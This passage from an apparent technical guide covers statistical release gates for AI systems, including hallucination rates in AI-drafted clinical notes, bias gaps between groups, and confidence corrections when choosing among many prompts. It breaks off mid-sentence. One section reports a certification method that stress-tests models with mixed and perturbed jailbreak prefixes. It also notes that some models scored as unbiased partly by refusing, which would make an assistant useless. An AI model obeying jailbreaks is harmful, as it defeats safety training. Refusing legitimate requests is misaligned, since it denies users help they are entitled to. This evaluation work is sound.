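Suppose a gate limits hallucinations to 2 percent of sentences. If all 12,999 sentences were independent, the exact binomial rule would give a 95 percent upper bound of about 1.7 percent, and the pooled notes would pass.

But if the model misunderstands a consultation, it may get several sentences of the note wrong at once. Statisticians describe this with an intra-class correlation, ρ, which is 0 if an error in one sentence tells nothing about the others in its note, and 1 if all the sentences in a note are right or wrong together. With m sentences per note, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than for independent sentences by a factor called the design effect:

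design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The notes average about 29 sentences. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 28 × 0.1 = 3.8, so the 12,999 sentences carry about as much information as 3,421 independent ones. If we scale down the error count in the same proportion, the exact rule gives an upper bound of about 1.9 percent. The pool still passes, but it would fail if ρ were slightly above 0.2.

The value of 0.1 is an assumption, but newer data suggest it is plausible. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, products that draft a note from a consultation. A panel of language models confirmed 10.5 percent of 5,898 suspected errors. The 95 percent interval is 9.7 to 11.3 percent if the suspected errors are assumed to be independent, and 8.9 to 12.1 percent without that assumption. The second interval is about twice as wide, which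 corresponds to a design effect of about 4.

The right cluster may be the consultation rather than the note. Asgari and colleagues compared versions on the same consultations, so the 450 notes probably cover not many more than 25 of them. With 25, each consultation would contribute about 520 sentences across all the experiments, and a much weaker correlation within consultations would loosen the bound more than the correlation within notes does. The table gives the bounds under several assumptions. Those for experiment 8 assume notes of average length.

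| Data and assumption | Design effect | Effective sentences | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notes, independent sentences | 1 | 12,999 | 1.7% |
| All notes, ρ = 0.1 within a note | 3.8 | 3,421 | 1.9% |
| All notes, ρ = 0.02 within a consultation | 11.4 | 1,142 | 2.2% |
| Experiment 8, independent sentences | 1 | 725 | 2.0% |
| Experiment 8, ρ = 0.1 within a note | 3.8 | 191 | 3.4% |

A release gate would test a single version, so the last two rows matter most. Experiment 8 had 8 hallucinated sentences, an observed rate of about 1.1 percent. The upper confidence bound on that rate is right at the limit if the sentences are independent and well over it if they are not.

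Putting an effective sample size into the binomial formula is only an approximation. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated texts nested within people and found that accurate intervals also need a degrees-of-freedom adjustment for the small number of clusters. With 25 clusters, the usual multiplier of 1.645 standard errors becomes 1.711. A team with its own labelled sentences doesn't have to guess ρ, because it can calculate the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends directly from how the errors fall within each group. These standard errors also work poorly with only a few groups.

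### Counting notes instead

It is simpler to test one note per consultation and count the notes that contain an error, because correlation between errors within a note then no longer matters. The article reports the number of errors in each experiment rather than the number of affected notes, but experiment 8 had only one major hallucination, so only one note was affected. One affected note in 25 gives an upper bound of 17.6 percent.

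Even with no major hallucinations in 25 notes, the upper bound would have been 11.3 percent. That is too few notes to show that an error belongs in the study's "very low" risk category, which covers errors that occur less than 1 percent of the time. A gate with a limit of 2 percent of notes would require 149 consultations without a major hallucination, the same number as for the support assistant's answers.

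Public buyers have relied on even smaller tests. *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that the province tested 20 approved scribe vendors using two simulated conversations. Nine vendors' products hallucinated patient information. For the other eleven, two conversations without a hallucination are compatible with a true rate of up to 78 percent of conversations. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) recommends minimum passing scores for accuracy in future purchases of AI systems, and the province's purchasing agency agreed. A passing score on two conversations would be a raw-score gate based on very little data.

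### Running the same question again

Labelled consultations are expensive, so a team might run the model several times on each one. The results of these runs are also clustered, because a consultation that is hard for the model in one run is usually hard in the next.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) works this out for tests of code-writing models. With N problems and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is (σ² + w/R)/N, where σ² is the variance in true success rates between problems and w is the average variance between runs of the same problem. More runs reduce only the w/R term. The correlation between runs of the same problem is ρ = σ²/(σ² + w), which makes the design effect 1 + (R − 1)ρ.

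Suppose the support assistant's team has 15 questions and runs each 10 times to reach the 150 answers it thinks it needs. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the answers are equivalent to about 27 independent ones. Adding more runs per question can never raise that number above 15/0.5 = 30. Repeated runs show how erratic the model is on a given question, but they can't replace new questions.

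### Limits for serious errors

So far the gate has treated all hallucinations alike, which can hide changes in their severity. Between experiments 3 and 8 in the preprint from Asgari and colleagues, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 but minor ones rose from 5 to 7, so the total fell only from 9 to 8. A gate on the total would treat the two prompts almost the same, although the one in experiment 8 may be a good deal safer.

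Doctors who use these tools also find that hallucinations vary widely in severity. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had physicians at a Californian health system rate 356 AI-drafted notes from their own clinics in 2024. The hallucinations ranged from advice on substance abuse that the clinician had never given, at the bottom of the severity scale, to a false statement that a patient had diabetes, near the top. The physicians found hallucinations in 41 notes (11.5 percent) but rated only 9 (2.5 percent) as posing a serious or imminent risk. The upper bound on the rate of serious cases is 4.4 percent if the notes are independent. However, the 31 physicians rated about 11 notes each, and a correlation of 0.1 within each physician's notes would raise the bound to about 5.5 percent.

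A single limit on hallucinations can control the wrong kind of error. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which contained an invented device, protocol or other false detail. Of the 500 answers, 89.8 percent had some hallucination, most often a citation that the authors could not verify, while 13.0 percent had one that could change treatment. Across the models, the first rate ranged from 73 to 100 percent and the second only from 10 to 16 percent. A limit on all hallucinations would therefore have favoured models that cite fewer papers. These rates come from a stress test, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use.

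One remedy is a weighted score in which a major error counts as several minor ones, but the choice of weight can decide which version wins. Experiment 8 had one major and seven minor hallucinations, and experiment 11 had two major and one minor. If a major hallucination counts as six minor ones, the two versions tie at 13. Experiment 11 wins at any lower weight, and experiment 8 at any higher one. Under a weighted score, avoiding enough trivial errors can also offset a dangerous one, and the exact binomial rule doesn't apply.

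Separate limits avoid this trade-off. The team might allow minor hallucinations in 10 percent of notes and major ones in 1 percent, and promote a candidate only if it passes both tests. Each test can keep α at 5 percent with no correction for multiple tests, because a candidate over either limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test for that limit. Good candidates are more likely to be rejected than under a single test, since they can fail either one. A third limit, on major omissions, would stop a version from passing simply by writing less.

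The stricter limit also determines how many consultations the test needs. Showing that fewer than 1 percent of notes contain a major hallucination takes at least 299 consultations without one, and more if the gate allows any. Serious errors may also cluster more tightly than trivial ones. Allaf and Ozcan estimate a correlation between answers to the same question of 0.83 for consequential hallucinations and 0.07 for hallucinations of any kind. The 0.83 can't go straight into the design effect formula, because their statistical model measures correlation on a different scale from the formula's ρ and their coding rules produce part of the gap between the two estimates. The higher estimate is still a reason to collect many different consultations instead of several notes on each.

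The team has to define "major" before the test, by what readers will do with the text. Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, adapted the major-minor split to a Japanese hospital. They counted an error as major if it could cause problems in managing the patient, such as planning rehabilitation or handing over care. About half of the errors they found in 11 summaries were major by that standard.

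How strictly reviewers apply the definition can matter more than the choice of product. Fox and colleagues re-reviewed part of their sample with the same reviewing model and evidence, but replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one. The share of suspected errors that the reviewer confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Under the strict standard of the full audit, 31.3 percent of the scribes' notes had at least one confirmed failure, and two clinicians who checked samples upheld 32 of 33 findings. A team that changes its review instructions has to set its limits again, because a limit set under one standard does not carry over to the other.

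## Showing that bias is below a limit

The exact binomial rule works for a limit on the share of biased answers, but a limit on the gap between two groups needs a different test. Suppose the support assistant's team will accept a gap of at most 2 percentage points, in either direction, between the rates at which the assistant wrongly refuses refunds to English-speaking and Spanish-speaking customers.

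### A safety test inside the training algorithm

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a test of this kind into the algorithm that trains a model. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and an allowed risk, δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

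Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the training data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the model it produces from those data. The δ plays the role of α in a release gate.

In one example, a model predicts the grade point averages of 43,303 students in Brazil over their first three semesters at university from their scores on nine entrance exams. The error is the predicted grade minus the actual one. The user wants the average errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05 grade points, with 95 percent confidence, so g is the size of that difference minus 0.05. The model may still predict higher grades for women if women do get higher grades, but it may not overrate one gender relative to the other.

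The algorithm splits the data into two parts. It uses one part to search for a model that predicts well and looks likely to pass the safety test. The search accounts for the form of that test, because a model whose gap is just under 0.05 would seldom pass. The algorithm then runs the test on the other part, which the search did not use. If the upper confidence bound on g is at or below zero, it returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

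The safety test can use either of two standard bounds on an average. For n measurements with average m and standard deviation s, Student's t-test gives an upper bound of m + t × s/√n, where t is about 1.645 for large samples at 95 percent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives m + R × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where R is the width of the range in which every measurement must lie and δ is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. To limit a gap in both directions, the test must bound both the gap and its negative.

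The choice between Hoeffding's inequality and the t-test greatly affects how much data is needed. On a four-point grade scale, an error can be anywhere from −4 to 4, so R is 8. Hoeffding's inequality then needs about 38,000 students to put the average error for just one gender within 0.05 points of its estimate. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the t-test needs about 700. The t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true, and Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such assumptions "quasi-Seldonian". An earlier paper on the framework, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), concedes that the strict versions tend to need too much data to be practical.

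The grades experiment compared two quasi-Seldonian algorithms with three standard methods: linear regression, a neural network and a random forest. All three standard methods tended to overpredict men's grades and underpredict women's. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms kept the difference within 0.05 points with about 95 percent probability.

Thomas and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness and with varying amounts of data. Across 250 trials, only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers reliably met all five. Two other methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each produced unfair results under at least one definition.

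An algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would satisfy the constraint, so the experiment also measured how often each algorithm returned a model. This rate, the power of the test, rose with the amount of data. The limit can also be relative to the current system. In a simulation of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, the algorithm could replace the current dosing policy only if there was sufficient confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. In 200 trials, it never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common, and it could find safe improvements with one to five months of data.

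A team that buys access to a language model usually can't change how the model is trained. It can still use the second half of the procedure, by settling on a candidate and then testing it on data that nobody used to write the prompt.

### Why a gap needs more data than a rate

Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 5 percent of valid refund requests in both languages, so there is no true gap. The team wants to show that the gap is under 2 points, and it wants a candidate like this one to pass 80 percent of the time. With n answers per group, the standard error of the observed gap is

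√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Each group adds its own variance, so the standard error is about 1.4 times that of a single rate measured on n answers.

The gate promotes the candidate if the observed gap, whichever way it points, plus 1.645 standard errors is below 2 points. This amounts to two tests at the 5 percent level, one for each direction. A candidate with a true gap of 2 points or more has to pass the test for that direction by luck, so its chance of promotion is at most about 5 percent. A candidate with no gap has to pass both, and for 80 percent power it can fail each one only 10 percent of the time. That adds another 1.282 standard errors of room, and the sample size is

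n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.0475 + 0.0475)/0.02² ≈ 2,034

The team therefore needs about 2,000 answers per group, or 4,000 in all. With that many answers, the largest observed gap that passes is about 0.9 points, less than half the limit. If the team only cared whether Spanish speakers did worse, about 1,470 answers per group would be enough.

By comparison, showing that a single rate of 5 percent is below a limit of 7 percent takes about 900 answers with the same margin, confidence and power. Showing that the gap between two groups is below its limit takes more than four times as many, mostly because each group adds variance and needs its own sample. The rest of the increase comes from having to rule out a gap in both directions.

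The formula also gives larger sample sizes for stricter limits and for candidates with a true gap between groups. Halving the limit to 1 point quadruples the sample to about 8,100 per group. If the limit stays at 2 points but the candidate has a true gap of 1 point, with error rates of 4.5 and 5.5 percent, reaching 80 percent power takes about 5,900 per group. These figures use the normal approximation, which is reasonable because each group of 2,000 should contain about 100 errors. For error rates near 1 percent or small samples, the team should use an exact method for two proportions.

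### Many groups and small groups

If the assistant serves customers in ten languages, a limit on the gap between any two of them requires all 45 pairs to pass. As with separate limits for major and minor hallucinations, the tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, but good candidates fail more often. With more groups, some pair is more likely to look far apart by chance.

This table gives the approximate sample needed for 80 percent power if every group has a true error rate of 5 percent and the limit on every gap is 2 points:

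| Groups | Pairs to compare | Answers per group | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2,000 | 4,100 |
| 5 | 10 | 3,400 | 17,000 |
| 10 | 45 | 4,400 | 44,000 |

An alternative rule puts a ceiling on each group's own error rate. To show that all five groups are below 7 percent, the team needs about 1,600 answers per group, less than half as many as it needs to show that the gaps between groups are below their limit. The ceiling protects the group that fares worst, but it would allow one language to have almost no errors and another to have an error rate of nearly 7 percent. If the team mainly worries about customers getting bad service, this is probably the better rule.

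Checking a small group can require a large random sample. If 3 percent of customers write in Portuguese, a random sample must have about 68,000 answers to include 2,034 in Portuguese. The team can avoid most of that work by sampling each language separately, as long as enough Portuguese questions exist.

Extra English answers can make up for only part of a shortage of Portuguese ones. Even with unlimited English answers, the team would need about 1,000 in Portuguese to show that the gap is below 2 points with 80 percent power. With 200, the smallest limit it could use at that power would be about 4.5 points. If 5 percent of those 200 answers had errors, the assistant could not pass a gate with a 2-point limit even if the measured English error rate were also 5 percent, because 1.645 standard errors would already be 2.5 points.

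A team with too little data on a small group to show that bias is below the limit can collect more data, set a looser limit for that group, or merge it with similar groups. Merging Portuguese with Spanish makes the test easier to pass, but a fault that affects only Portuguese speakers may not show up in the combined rate.

### When the customers change

The result of a safety test applies to people like those in the test data. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 1 percent of valid requests from English speakers. For Spanish speakers, the rate is 1 percent on the website and 5 percent in the phone app. If a fifth of Spanish speakers use the app, their overall rate is 1.8 percent, and the gap between the two groups is 0.8 points. If half of them later use the app, the gap grows to 2 points, although the assistant has not changed.

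Giguere and colleagues extended the Seldonian test to this case in 2022. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), the user must know each group's share of the population in the place of deployment, or at least an interval for it. The method then uses held-out data to compute an upper bound on unfairness for that population. If the support team knew only that between 20 and 50 percent of Spanish speakers would use the app, it would have to plan for 50 percent, and a 2-point limit would leave no room for sampling error.

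Such changes affect some fairness measures less than others. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers what happens when the true outcome becomes more common in one group but the classifier treats each kind of case as before. Equalized odds, which compares error rates among people with the same true outcome, does not change, though other measures can.

Suppose an assistant that handles refunds refuses 3 percent of valid requests and 90 percent of invalid ones from Spanish speakers. If the share of their requests that are invalid rises from 10 to 20 percent, their total refusal rate rises from 11.7 to 20.4 percent. The assistant could then fail a limit on the gap in total refusal rates only because the share of invalid requests changed. The rate of wrong refusals among valid requests stays at 3 percent, so it is a more stable basis for the gate.

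The team may not know what kind of change to expect. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives limits on how much unfairness can grow if the population changes by no more than a given amount, whatever the cause. Its example is an income predictor trained on US data from 2014 and reused on data from 2018. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) train predictors to stay stable as the mix of protected groups changes. Their guarantees cover a range of mixes without requiring knowledge of which one will occur. These results protect against more changes than the Giguere method does, but a guarantee that covers many populations is generally harder to meet than one for a known population.

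### Prompts that differ only in the group named

A team can ask a language model the same question twice and change only the group that the prompt mentions. Researchers call these counterfactual prompts. They avoid a problem with comparing real customers, which is that customers from different groups may also ask different questions.

Pairs can also reduce the amount of data needed, because a question that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other. If errors in the two versions have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the gap falls by half. The test for a 2-point gap then needs about 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 answers, instead of 4,000.

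*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMCert-B, a system that computes confidence bounds on bias, starting from a set of prompts that are identical except for a word such as "male" or "female". The group that word names must be irrelevant to a good answer, so a question about preparing for parenthood would not qualify if the best advice differed for men and women.

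The system then draws a random prefix and puts it in front of every prompt in the set. The model answers each prompt separately, and an automatic detector marks the set of answers as biased if they treat the groups differently, so each prefix gives one yes-or-no result. After 50 prefixes, the exact Clopper-Pearson method turns the count of unbiased results into lower and upper bounds, at 95 percent confidence, on the probability of unbiased answers.

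Chaudhary and colleagues drew the prefixes in three ways:

- Random prefixes are meaningless strings of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.
- Mixtures start from a well-known jailbreak, a text written to get around a model's safety training, then insert instructions from other jailbreaks and change a few tokens at random.
- Soft prefixes add random noise to the numbers that represent the jailbreak inside the model, so they work only on models whose internals are open.

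The gender bias test used 250 unfinished sentences about professions, and the racial bias test used 48 statements of stereotypes. The table gives results for some of the models, all from 2024 or earlier. The first two columns of figures are observed rates of unbiased answers for the gender prompts. The last two are the average lower and upper bounds with mixtures of jailbreaks.

| Model | Gender, no prefix | Gender, unmodified jailbreak | Gender, mixtures | Race, mixtures |
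|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 22–42% | 85–99% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44–67% | 66–88% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, filters off | 99.2% | 74.1% | 60–83% | 73–93% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80–96% | 93–100% |
| Llama-2 13B | 99.8% | 99.7% | 91–100% | 93–100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92–100% | 93–100% |

Without a prefix, all six models gave unbiased answers to the gender prompts at least 99 percent of the time. Their rates differed widely under mixtures of jailbreaks. GPT-4 resisted the unmodified jailbreak almost perfectly but did worse on variations of it, which a test with one fixed jailbreak would have missed. Larger models were not consistently less biased than smaller ones.

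Most customers of a support assistant will never type a jailbreak, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. They suit a gate that tests resistance to attack. For ordinary use, the team could draw random prefixes from the openings of real conversations. Chaudhary and colleagues advise developers to use prompts that are common in their own application.

Fifty samples are also too few for a strict limit. Even if all 50 are unbiased, the two-sided 95 percent interval for the unbiased rate runs from 93 to 100 percent, so up to 7 percent of answers could still be biased. To show with the one-sided rule that the rate of biased results is below 2 percent, the team would need 149 unbiased results in a row for each sentence. The samples need no human reviewers, so this takes little more than computing time.

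If the limit applies to the average over all 250 sentences, the team can pool the 12,500 results and get a much tighter bound. That bound holds only for these sentences. To draw conclusions about other professions and wordings, the team has to treat results on the same sentence as a cluster, like the sentences of one clinical note.

The method's gender-bias detector agreed with people in only 76 percent of cases, so its errors could easily be larger than a limit of a few percent. The method also counts a refusal to answer either version as unbiased, and some of the good results for GPT-4, Claude and Llama came from refusals. The team therefore needs a separate limit on refusals, or it may promote an assistant that avoids bias by refusing so often that it is useless.

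The share of biased pairs also differs from the gap between groups. If the answers favour men in 5 percent of pairs and women in another 5 percent, the gap is zero but 10 percent of pairs are biased. Which one to limit depends on the harm. An insulting answer is harmful even if a customer from another group gets one too, but for refunds the team may care mostly about whether one group loses out overall.

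Changing the group mentioned in a request can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the group, because models also respond differently to harmless rewording. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore uses paraphrases as a baseline. Suppose swapping "he" for "she" changes the assistant's decision on 6 percent of refund requests, but rewording the request changes it on 5 percent. Most of the 6 percent would then probably reflect general instability. The team would still want to fix that instability, but a prompt instruction about gender is unlikely to help.

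A later certification system, *Lumos* (2025), keeps the same basic design for counterfactual bias. It adds a shared random prefix to each pair of prompts and has an external classifier judge the two answers. Users can also specify properties other than bias, so a team could in principle express its bias limit and its other limits in the same form.

### Bias rates that laboratories publish

Companies that build chatbots have published bias rates for their own products. In October 2024, OpenAI compared ChatGPT's answers to the same requests from users whose names suggested different genders or ethnicities. OpenAI used a language model to check the differences for harmful stereotypes. This check found them in about 0.1 percent of cases on average, and in up to about 1 percent for some tasks on older models.

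In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of real traffic that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 percent at 95 percent confidence would require a sample of about 30,000 responses, even if none of them were biased.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that uses paired prompts. Each pair asked for help with the same task from opposite political sides, and a language model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful. On 1,350 pairs, the answers were even-handed 95 percent of the time for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 94 percent for its Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sampling error alone is about one percentage point either way, so the test barely distinguishes the two models.

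Outside researchers have found much higher rates on harder questions. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) tested models on counterfactual questions about care for seriously ill patients. The questions were written to bring out bias, and the pooled bias rate was 26 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 20 to 31 percent. The rates differed significantly between graders, so the choice of grader could decide whether a candidate near the limit passes.

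None of these figures can serve directly as a limit for the support assistant, because they have different denominators. If one in a hundred ChatGPT responses concerned politics, a bias rate of 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones. All these rates are also for models that their makers have since replaced.

### Ratios in employment law

US employment law has its own numerical test for bias, the four-fifths rule, which compares the rates at which different groups are selected. It applies to selection procedures such as hiring tests, including software that ranks applicants, so it would not cover the support assistant. If an employer hires 60 percent of the men who apply and 45 percent of the women, the ratio is 0.75. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages a group.

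The basic rule uses the observed ratio, like a raw-score gate. Suppose a test truly selects 20 percent of both men and women, and 50 of each apply. The observed ratio will still fall below four fifths about 56 percent of the time. The guidelines that contain the rule make some allowance for this. They let agencies disregard a large difference that rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and treat a smaller one as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

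The four-fifths rule would be far more demanding if it required a stated confidence. If both groups have a true selection rate of 20 percent, an employer would need nearly 1,400 applicants from each group, which few employers have for one job, to have an 80 percent chance of showing at 95 percent confidence that the true ratio is above four fifths in both directions.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the employer counts. If a tool wrongly rejects 1 percent of qualified men and 3 percent of qualified women, the ratio of correct acceptances is 97 to 99, or 0.98, which passes easily even though the error rate for women is three times as high. A limit on the gap in error rates would be a better test for faults that are rare but serious.

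The rule's federal status is uncertain. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, described the guidelines as still in effect but unconstitutional. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC had not yet issued a final rule but planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

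Rescission would not end liability for unequal effects, because that liability comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The EEOC can issue binding Title VII regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* warns employers tempted to cut back on four-fifths calculations that less federal scrutiny does not remove the legal risk.

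Title VII also places the burden of proof differently from a release gate. The complainant must show that a particular practice causes the unequal effect. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with a less unequal effect. The Office of Legal Counsel would make the employer's part much easier by presuming that practices are job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. It would also require complainants to rule out other causes of the difference.

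The employer never has to prove that the gap is small. When there is too little data to show whether there is a gap, the complaint fails, whereas a confidence-bounded gate would block the release. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* describes an algorithm built to this weaker standard, which requires only that nobody could use the available data to show with high confidence that a model discriminates by more than the limit. The algorithm can return a model from any amount of data, and the paper describes its guarantees as unsatisfying for that reason.

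Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor examine the tool within the year before its use. The audit must calculate selection rates and ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor may leave a group out of the ratio calculation if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

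The law sets no minimum ratio or confidence level and requires the employer to prove only that the audit took place. Under it, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone bring a discrimination claim. In December 2025, the New York State comptroller published an audit that found the city's enforcement system, which relied mainly on complaints, ineffective.

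A company that sells a hiring tool in the city might therefore publish the required ratios, face no Title VII claim, and still fail its own release gate. This would be the normal result for a tool with few applicants from some groups, and the company would have to find more test data before it could release the tool.

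## Choosing one prompt out of many candidates

The gates so far have each tested one finished candidate. But a team often writes many prompts, or has a program write them, and ships one that passes. Suppose the support assistant's team has 20 prompts that all hallucinate exactly 2 percent of the time, which is the limit, and tests each at α = 5 percent. Each prompt has a 5 percent chance of passing. If they pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes and is shipped is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent.

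The winning prompt's score also understates its true hallucination rate. If the team runs each of these 20 prompts on 200 questions, the lowest count will average about 0.9 hallucinations. That is an observed rate of about 0.4 percent, a fifth of the true rate.

### Dividing the allowed risk

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of K prompts at level α/K, so that each bad prompt has at most an α/K chance of passing. It relies on the union bound: the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances. The chance that any bad prompt passes is therefore at most K × α/K = α. With 20 prompts and an α of 5 percent, the team tests each prompt at 0.25 percent.

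With no faults allowed, a prompt at the 2 percent limit must then pass at most 0.25 percent of the time, so n has to be at least ln 0.0025 / ln 0.98 = 296.6. Each prompt needs 297 fault-free answers, where one prompt alone needed 149. The table shows how the price grows:

| Prompts tested | α for each | Fault-free answers each needs | Answers to grade in all | Chance that a given prompt with a true rate of 1% passes |
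|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 149 | 149 | 22% |
| 5 | 1% | 228 | 1,140 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 297 | 5,940 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 377 | 37,700 | 2% |
| 500 | 0.01% | 456 | 228,000 | 1% |

The number of answers per prompt grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of K. The total grows much faster because reviewers have to grade every prompt's answers, even when all the prompts share the same questions. A rule that allows some faults also requires more answers. To give a prompt with a true rate of 1 percent an 80 percent chance of passing, the team needs roughly 2,100 answers at the corrected level, compared with 969 for a single candidate.

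Needing only one prompt to pass helps offset the stricter test. If all 20 had a true rate of 1 percent and passed independently, at least one would pass about 65 percent of the time. Real prompts are rarely independent, because they tend to fail on the same questions. Twenty nearly identical prompts behave almost like one, so the chance of a false promotion would be close to 5 percent even without a correction. The union bound holds even when prompts are dependent, so the correction is still valid for such prompts but stricter than necessary.

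Choosing a prompt first and testing it afterwards often takes fewer graded answers. The team could grade 100 answers from each of the 20 prompts, pick the best, and run the gate on that prompt alone with new questions and no correction. Selection would use 2,000 of the same 5,940 graded answers, leaving 3,940 for the finalist, which is nearly enough for 80 percent power at a true rate of 1.5 percent. The 100 answers per prompt may be too few to find the best one, but a poor choice only makes a block more likely and keeps the chance of a false promotion at or below 5 percent.

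Fixed-sequence testing is a middle course. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes it alongside the Bonferroni correction. The team ranks the prompts on separate data, then tests them in that order, each at the full 5 percent, and stops at the first failure. A bad prompt can be promoted only if the first bad prompt in the order passes, so the total risk of promoting one is at most 5 percent, however long the list is. The weakness is that if the first prompt fails by chance, testing stops, even if the second prompt is excellent.

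### Prompt Risk Control

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, brought this kind of guarantee to the choice of prompts. Earlier work had used the same statistics to set thresholds and other adjustable parts of machine-learning systems. Their method, published at the ICLR conference in 2024, takes these inputs:

- a list of candidate prompts, fixed in advance
- a sample of questions drawn from the use the team has in mind
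- a loss, which scores each answer, usually from 0 (good) to 1 (bad)
- a risk measure, which turns the losses of a whole population into one number
- the highest acceptable risk and the allowed probability of error (their α and δ, which are τ and α here)

The method computes an upper confidence bound on the risk of each prompt and returns every prompt whose bound is under the limit. It corrects the bounds for the number of prompts so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every returned prompt meets the limit. The team may therefore pick any of them, such as the most helpful one, and may use the same data to choose.

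The risk measure is the main addition to the gates described so far. To limit the average loss, the method uses Hoeffding's inequality or a tighter bound that also uses the binomial distribution. But an average can hide a small share of very bad answers, so a team may prefer to limit the loss at a high quantile. One example in the paper requires at least 92.5 percent of a chatbot's answers to have a toxicity score below 0.05. This means at most 7.5 percent may score 0.05 or higher, so the exact binomial rule could also test it.

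The average over the worst cases, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), needs more. If Q(u) is the loss that a share u of answers stay at or below, the average over the worst 1 − β of answers is

CVaR = (1/(1 − β)) × ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from β to 1

To bound the tail average, the method finds a curve that lies above the whole of Q with the stated confidence, then averages that curve over the tail. The simplest such curve comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and shifts the observed quantiles by ε = √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). For 500 answers at 95 percent confidence, ε is 5.5 percentage points. Even if all 500 answers scored 0, the curve would allow 5.5 percent of future answers to have the maximum loss of 1, and the bound on the average of the worst 15 percent would be 5.5/15, or about 0.36.

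That is very loose, since the exact binomial bound for zero faults in 500 limits the share of answers with any loss to 0.6 percent, which would put the same average below 0.04. The Berk–Jones method, which Zollo and colleagues also use, tightens the curve in the tails, where the uniform shift loosens the bound most. The same curve works for every measure based on quantiles, so a team can bound several of them for a prompt without further correction.

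A worst-case average is useful only when answers differ in severity. If each answer is scored 1 for faulty or 0 for not faulty, and 2 percent are faulty, the average over the worst 15 percent is always 2/15, which the team could calculate from the 2 percent rate alone.

The method can also bound how unevenly losses fall on users. One measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same loss and close to 1 when a few people have nearly all of it. It can be calculated without knowing who belongs to which group. However, a prompt that serves everyone equally badly has a Gini coefficient of 0, so the team also needs a limit on the level of loss. Where groups are known, the method can instead bound the difference between, for example, the median losses of men and women, by subtracting the lower bound for one group from the upper bound for the other.

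The experiments used open models that are now old:

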